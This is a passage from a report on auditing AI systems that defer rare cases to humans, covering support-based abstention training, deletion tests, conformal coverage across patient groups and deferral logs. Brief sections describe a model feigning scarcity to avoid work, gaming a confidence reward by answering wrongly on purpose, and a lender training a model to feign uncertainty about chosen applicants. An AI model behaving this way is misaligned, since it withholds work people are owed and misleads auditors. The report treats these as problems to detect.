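1. **Withhold topics.** Choose several hundred topics from many fields and decide at random whether the training text keeps none of the documents about each, one, ten, a hundred or all of them. Invented people are the easiest topics to control, because no other text mentions them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) already uses synthetic biographies, and tests models on people who were absent from training.
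2. **Measure support.** For each question, count the remaining documents that link its subject to the answer. Record separately how often the model is right.
3. **Label by the count.** Train the model to report a range with every answer, such as "no documents" or "one to nine". Train it only on the range, because an example that included the answer would add to the support it describes.
4. **Test on withheld topics.** Leave some topics out of the labelled examples altogether, including topics unlike any of the labelled ones. The reported range should still follow the count there.

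The site would then apply its threshold to the reported range. Because the model always gives both an answer and a range, training can't teach it to refuse every question, and the site can adjust the threshold when the surveyor's price changes. Models' activations differ between well-known and obscure names, which gives some reason to think a model could learn to make such a report. The last step is the most likely to fail, since Yax and colleagues found that learned accuracy stays local. The proposal would also take a lot of compute, because withholding text means training a model again. A first trial could use a small model, or teach an existing one about invented people who appear in different numbers of documents.

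Even if the report is accurate, it could lead to too much deferral. A question with no supporting documents may still have an answer the model can work out, such as which of two numbers is larger. The site should combine the range with a confidence estimate, and drop the range if it doesn't help predict errors.

The model might also learn to rely on surface cues instead of support. If most of the withheld topics were villages, it could learn to report low support for every village, much as one Gemma model declined questions about people but almost never about cities. Choosing the withheld topics at random helps because famous-sounding and obscure-sounding names are then equally likely to lose their documents. Yang and colleagues used a check that would also work here, shuffling their models' decisions among problems from the same benchmark. Scores fell by 3 to 10 points, so the models had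 not simply learned which benchmarks were hard.

Finally, a model could claim scarcity to avoid work. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that "I don't know" is usually rewarded without checking, whereas an attempted answer is rewarded only if it is right. Confidence rewards can create a similar incentive if they score only the accuracy of the reported confidence, by its squared error. A model with a 40% chance of being right then scores 0.76 on average when it reports 40%, but it could get a full 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a large enough reward for right answers.

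During training, a developer who has measured how many documents cover a subject can check a model's claim that they are scarce. If the model reports no documents on a subject that has a thousand, the developer can penalize the report. The developer should also grade the rest of the reply. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models abstained on invented terms, and 17% still contained false statements about related subjects.

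## Auditing a scarcity trigger

A valuation site may refer a windmill to a surveyor because its trigger responds to odd words in the listing, or to low confidence of any kind, rather than to scarcity. An auditor, who could be a regulator, a customer or someone inside the firm, needs evidence on four points.

| What should be true | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| The score follows support | Delete comparable cases and see whether deferral rises |
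| Deferred cases would have gone worse if answered | Record the system's unused answers and compare them with the outcomes |
| Answered rare cases meet the error target | Count the errors among them and compute an upper bound |
| The system doesn't defer well-supported cases needlessly | Check how often it withholds right answers despite having many comparable cases |

### Deleting the comparable cases

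Unusual homes are often hard to value, so a score that tracks difficulty can look as if it tracks scarcity. An auditor can tell the two apart by hiding comparable sales, which changes scarcity but not the home. If the site has 260 sales comparable to a semi-detached house, the auditor hides all but ten, submits the same house again, and checks whether the site now refers it to a human. Hiding 250 sales of terraced houses instead should make no difference. Repeating the test with 100, 50 and 25 comparable sales left shows whether the threshold is where the operator says it is. These tests take minutes if the score is calculated from stored records.

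If the support is in a model's training text, the auditor has to retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues did this, but they measured accuracy rather than abstention. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests methods for tracing answers to training examples, has useful rules for choosing what to delete. It uses only facts that the full model got right and whose two names occur together in at least ten sentences. It doesn't delete names that occur in 30,000 sentences or more, such as "Europe", because that would remove much of a subject along with the fact. It also skips pairs like Italy and Italian, where one name reveals the other.

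*It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to a deletion test of abstention in a language model. The researchers trained small models only on synthetic text they had generated from about 58,000 known articles, then asked the largest model what it knew about various subjects. It declined to answer for 20% of the subjects in those articles and for 67% of 600 subjects missing from them. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims about the missing subjects were right, compared with 82% for subjects in the articles.

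The articles came mostly from a list that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, so the missing subjects were less prominent and might have been harder. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the result, because a model of similar active size trained on web text was about equally accurate on both sets (83% and 81%) and declined only 7% of the missing subjects. About a fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so other models may not respond the same way. The comparison also covers only whether a subject was present or absent, so it can't show whether one article about a subject leads to more abstention than fifty.

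An auditor who can't delete anything has to rely on statistics. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a suitable design. It uses the model's confidence and the question's difficulty to predict whether the model will abstain, then adds a measure of how closely the question matches available reference material. If such a measure still helps to predict deferral after accounting for confidence and difficulty, the trigger is probably responding to something besides difficulty. This is weaker evidence than deletion would give, because some other feature of rare questions could produce the same pattern.

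### What would have happened otherwise

To judge whether deferring helped, the auditor needs to know what the system would have answered. The simplest way is to have the site value every home, including those it refers, and store the unused valuations where the surveyor can't see them. When a referred home sells, the auditor can compare both valuations with the sale price.

An outside auditor may see only the answers that the system gives. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the withheld answers as missing data to estimate how well the system would have done if it could never abstain. They show that this requires the system to have some chance of answering every kind of case. If the site always refers windmills to a human, the auditor would see the same record whether its hidden valuations of them were perfect or absurd.

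Suppose the site answers a random 5% of the cases that its trigger flags. Of 1,000 requests, it answers 800 normally and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 5%. It flags the other 200, answers ten of them, and gets four wrong. If it had answered all 200, it would have gotten an estimated 80 wrong, or 40%. The trigger seems to have found the right cases, but four errors in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The auditor would need answers to many more randomly chosen flagged cases to say how much the trigger helps.

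Letting the AI answer a random sample of flagged cases could harm someone, and Choe and colleagues suggest that a policy may be needed to require this in safety-critical uses. Storing the AI's answers without using them avoids the risk because a person still decides. Neither method helps if the outcome is never known, as when a lender turns away an applicant and doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. A valuation can also influence the outcome, since an owner who hears "£300,000" may ask for that price.

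The same records also show needless deferral. Choe and colleagues discuss a measure by Condessa and others that counts the right answers a system gives plus the wrong answers it withholds. On the ten homes used earlier to compare scores, a rule that answers whenever there are at least ten comparable sales gives five right answers and withholds one wrong one, for a score of six out of ten. Answering for the same number of homes, but choosing those with the most confident valuations, scores eight. The scarcity rule loses points on the houseboat and the chapel because it withholds the site's correct valuations of both.

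Neither of those two homes had many comparable sales. An auditor should also check terraces and flats for a separate fault, the needless deferral of well-supported cases. Jung and Gonen made a similar check by asking language models about invented concepts and about common ones, which occur at least 500 times in a large corpus. Most models declined to answer about the invented concepts much more often. But the models that declined those most often also tended to decline more of the common ones, so part of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

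### Fifty-nine cases without an error

Suppose an operator promises that the site errs on at most 5% of the unusual homes it values. An auditor who checks 59 unusual homes and finds no errors can support that promise with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for ten cases without a failure, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If there is one error, the auditor needs 93 homes, and if there are two, 124.

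A good system can easily fail this test. If the site's true error rate on unusual homes is 1%, a fifth of what was promised, it has only a 55% chance of getting 59 in a row right. At 2%, the chance is 30%.

The trigger makes the shortage worse by withholding the cases the auditor wants to count. If a site receives twelve windmills a year and the AI answers for half of them, it would take almost ten years to supply 59 cases. There are three ways to get more evidence, and each adds an assumption.

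**Pooling** means counting windmills together with other unusual homes, assuming, as before, that the site's error rates on them are similar. A pool of 93 homes with one error passes, even if only four of the homes are windmills and the error was on one of them. The auditor should therefore choose the pool before seeing the results, and report how many homes of each kind it contains.

**Simulated rarity** deliberately makes a common kind of case rare. The auditor can hide nearly all the bungalow sales from the site, then test it on hundreds of bungalows whose prices are known. This assumes that the site treats a bungalow without records as it would a windmill, which it may not, because a bungalow still resembles other houses. For language models, *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) offers a more controlled version, which plants biographies of invented people in the training text a set number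 of times, worded differently each time, and measures how many facts the model recalls. An auditor could use the same material to measure abstention.

Jung and Gonen suggest using invented concepts as a substitute for rare ones, meaning those that appear at most 15 times in the corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. This is good support for using invented concepts to compare how cautious models are. But an invented village has no true population, so asking about it can't show whether a model's answers about rare real villages are right, or whether the model was wrong to withhold them.

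**Monitoring over time** adds up cases as they arrive and assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Ten years of windmills would span several models and large changes in house prices. Repeated checking also weakens the test. Suppose an auditor checks after 59 cases, again after 93 if there was an error, and once more after 124. A system with an error rate of exactly 5% then has about a 9% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%. Confidence sequences, which Choe and colleagues adapt to withheld answers, give bounds that remain valid however often the auditor checks, but they need more cases to reach the same conclusion.

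### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports an unusually detailed audit of models that use one clinic visit to forecast a patient's brain scans, other disease markers and test scores up to four years later. This is a different team from the Zhong and colleagues who pooled cases by type of error. Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast. The researchers used data on 400 patients from one study and 658 from another. They chose nine characteristics, such as age and severity of dementia, and for most of them named the group at highest risk before looking at the results. With two forecasting models and two coverage targets, this made 68 combinations.

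Overall coverage met its target in all 68 combinations, but coverage for the high-risk group was more than one percentage point too low in 57 of them. The paper's summary attributes all 57 to ranges calibrated on everyone together. In its detailed results, those ranges failed in 44% of combinations and ranges calibrated separately for each group failed in 71%, so the 57 appears to include any combination where either method failed. On average, the ranges calibrated on everyone fell 6.1 points short for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of disease. They had no average shortfall for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, partly because high coverage in some groups offset low coverage in others. For example, coverage for patients aged 80 or over was about five points short.

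The two methods failed for different reasons. Separate calibration failed because the groups were small. With a target of 95%, the ranges covered only 58% of visits by patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The standard method would have given the smallest groups an infinite range, but the researchers considered that useless at the bedside. They used the largest past error instead, which limits coverage to n/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases in the group. In effect, they turned off conformal prediction's built-in scarcity trigger, so the audit measured coverage without it.

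Calibrating on all patients together failed because some groups have heavier tails, meaning that their forecasts are far off more often, so a single range width is too narrow for them. With a target of 90%, it covered 83% of visits by patients who scored above 4 on a standard scale of dementia severity. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The overall miss rate of 10% limits how often forecasts can miss for a large group. At most 20% can miss for a group that makes up half of all visits, but all of them could miss for a group that makes up a tenth.

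The repair has three parts:

1. Calibrate each group separately, which gives the groups with heavy tails wider ranges.
2. Rotate the data through ten rounds, so that nearly every patient can serve as a calibration case for a model that didn't train on them. This raised the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to about 78, when a 95% target needs at least 19.
3. Never let a group's range be narrower than the one calibrated on everyone.

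With a 95% target, coverage for the patients with severe dementia was 87.5% using one width for everyone, 72.5% using separate calibration and 95% using the full repair. But the full repair made their ranges roughly 1.6 times as wide as the pooled range. It also weakens the theoretical guarantee, to only about 80% coverage for a 90% target, although observed coverage was usually close to the target.

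The repair fell short where small groups and heavy tails coincided. Patients with both the risky gene variant and severe dementia supplied only about 12 calibration visits, and their coverage stayed at 91%, below the 95% target. The audit itself also had few cases to test. The 95% coverage for severe dementia means that the ranges covered 38 of 40 test visits. Even if those visits were independent, true coverage could be as low as 85%.

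Calibrating each group separately doesn't always help. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted what 4,591 Americans expected from AI and divided them into twelve groups by race and education, the smallest with 32 calibration cases. With their best model, separate calibration widened the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Moving each group's threshold partway toward the overall one, furthest for the smallest groups, reduced the gap to 13.3 points, about the same as without separate calibration.

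Much of that gap may come from small test samples. Rafe and Das repeated the experiment with 100 random divisions of the data and measured the gap each time. When they averaged each group's coverage over all the divisions before comparing the groups, the groups differed by only 5.6 points under ordinary calibration. With a dozen small groups, one will usually appear poorly covered by chance, so an auditor should not treat the worst result in a single test as that group's true coverage.

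### Who gets deferred

People who differ from the majority have fewer comparable cases, so a scarcity trigger will refer them to a human more often. This can help them if a specialist sees them sooner, but it can also mean weeks of waiting, extra forms and a fee that other people don't pay. The deferral rate doesn't show which of these happened, so an auditor needs to compare the final error rate, delay and cost for each group, including the cases that humans decided.

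*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) shows that letting a model abstain can also widen the accuracy gap between groups while average accuracy improves. For example, if a hypothetical site values 900 ordinary homes and 100 unusual ones, withholding its least confident answers could raise its average accuracy but widen the gap between the two types of home.

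| | Ordinary homes | Unusual homes | All homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate when answering everything | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Homes answered after abstention begins | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Errors among those | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Error rate among answers | 2% | 50% | 5.2% |

The overall figure improves greatly, but owners of unusual homes are worse off. The site refuses to answer half of them, and its answers to the rest are less reliable than before. This happens when the site is most confident about the unusual homes it misjudges, which are the ones that look ordinary on its form.

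According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, the widening occurs when a model relies on misleading shortcuts, and the model's accuracy before it abstains strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. Jones and colleagues had better results with models that started out equally accurate for every group, and the survey describes a training method that aims for this by improving performance on the worst-off group. Jones and colleagues left open how to weigh the unfairness of deferring some groups more than others, and a scarcity trigger raises that question directly. It might stop the site from answering for those 50 unusual homes, which would remove the confident errors, but their owners would then depend entirely on the speed and quality of the surveyor's work.

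### Feigned uncertainty

A lender that refuses a group of applicants outright risks a discrimination claim. It could instead label them "uncertain" and send them into a review so slow that many give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender can train a model to be uncertain about chosen applicants. The training moves the model's probabilities for these applicants close to even while keeping the right answer slightly ahead. At the setting the paper uses for loans, with two possible answers, the right one gets about 60%. If the lender requires 70% confidence, it will send nearly all of these applicants to review.

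In one experiment, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the change.

The change does show up in the model's calibration, because the model reports about 60% confidence for these applicants but is right about nearly all of them. Rabanser and colleagues propose detecting this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a particular model, so that it can't substitute another. It then runs that model on reference cases chosen by the auditor and proves that the reported confidences came from it. Finally, it groups the cases by confidence and proves whether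 the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every group. The auditor learns the result without seeing the model's parameters.

For the loan model, the gap in the affected confidence group was 11 percentage points. The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for a thousand. For an image model, it took about 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for a thousand.

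The method can't detect everything:

- **Targets missing from the reference cases.** Detection weakened as the researchers removed targeted people from the reference data. An auditor with few examples of a minority can't protect that minority this way.
- **Intent.** An innocent model can also be badly calibrated, so a failed check is only a reason to investigate.
- **Mild suppression.** A smaller reduction in confidence is harder to see, though it also makes the targets harder for the lender to separate from everyone else.
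- **Poor ranking.** Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration alone can't fix errors in how a score orders cases. A model can therefore pass and still defer the wrong people.

The experiments used a trigger based on the model's confidence. A trigger that counts comparable cases gives a dishonest lender another way to avoid certain people. The lender can delete records of those people, or define similarity so narrowly that they have no comparable cases. It doesn't have to falsify the model's confidence, so the calibration check still passes. Storing the model's unused answers would be a better defense, because an auditor could see that the lender was withholding predictions that were nearly always right.

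### What abstention benchmarks measure

A public benchmark would save each auditor from inventing tests. The best-known one, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), combines 20 datasets and has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on opinion, concerns events after the model's training, omits necessary facts, or leaves the user's intention unclear. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. The benchmark also includes answerable questions to detect models that abstain too often.

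Among models of that time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, size made almost no difference to abstention. Extra reasoning training reduced it by 24% on average. But none of the six categories varies how much training data supports a question.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out a related gap in AbstentionBench, which labels questions by whether anyone could answer them and doesn't separate out those whose answers are beyond the model's reach. A model that abstains on an obscure but answerable question would therefore lose marks, even if its answer would have been wrong. The medical benchmark by Machcha and colleagues removes key facts from exam questions, so it too varies the question rather than how much support the model has for answering it.

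Jung and Gonen compare concepts with different corpus counts, but rare concepts differ from common ones in more than frequency. The synthetic models in *It's All Training* come closer to isolating frequency because their developers controlled the training text, though only by including or excluding whole subjects. The training recipe proposed earlier, which varies the number of documents about each topic, would also provide a direct benchmark.

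### What a deferral log should record

Most of these tests are impossible to run afterwards unless the system kept the right records. For every case, answered or deferred, the log should contain:

- the input as the system received it, with the date and the versions of the model and the stored cases;
- the scarcity score, the threshold, and which past cases counted as comparable;
- the answer the system gave or would have given, and its confidence;
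- the probability of deferral, if the system answers some flagged cases at random;
- who received the case, what they were told, and any information they added;
- their decision, how long it took, and what it cost the person concerned;
- the eventual outcome, or a note that nobody will ever learn it;
- the groups the auditor will compare, where the law allows the operator to record them.
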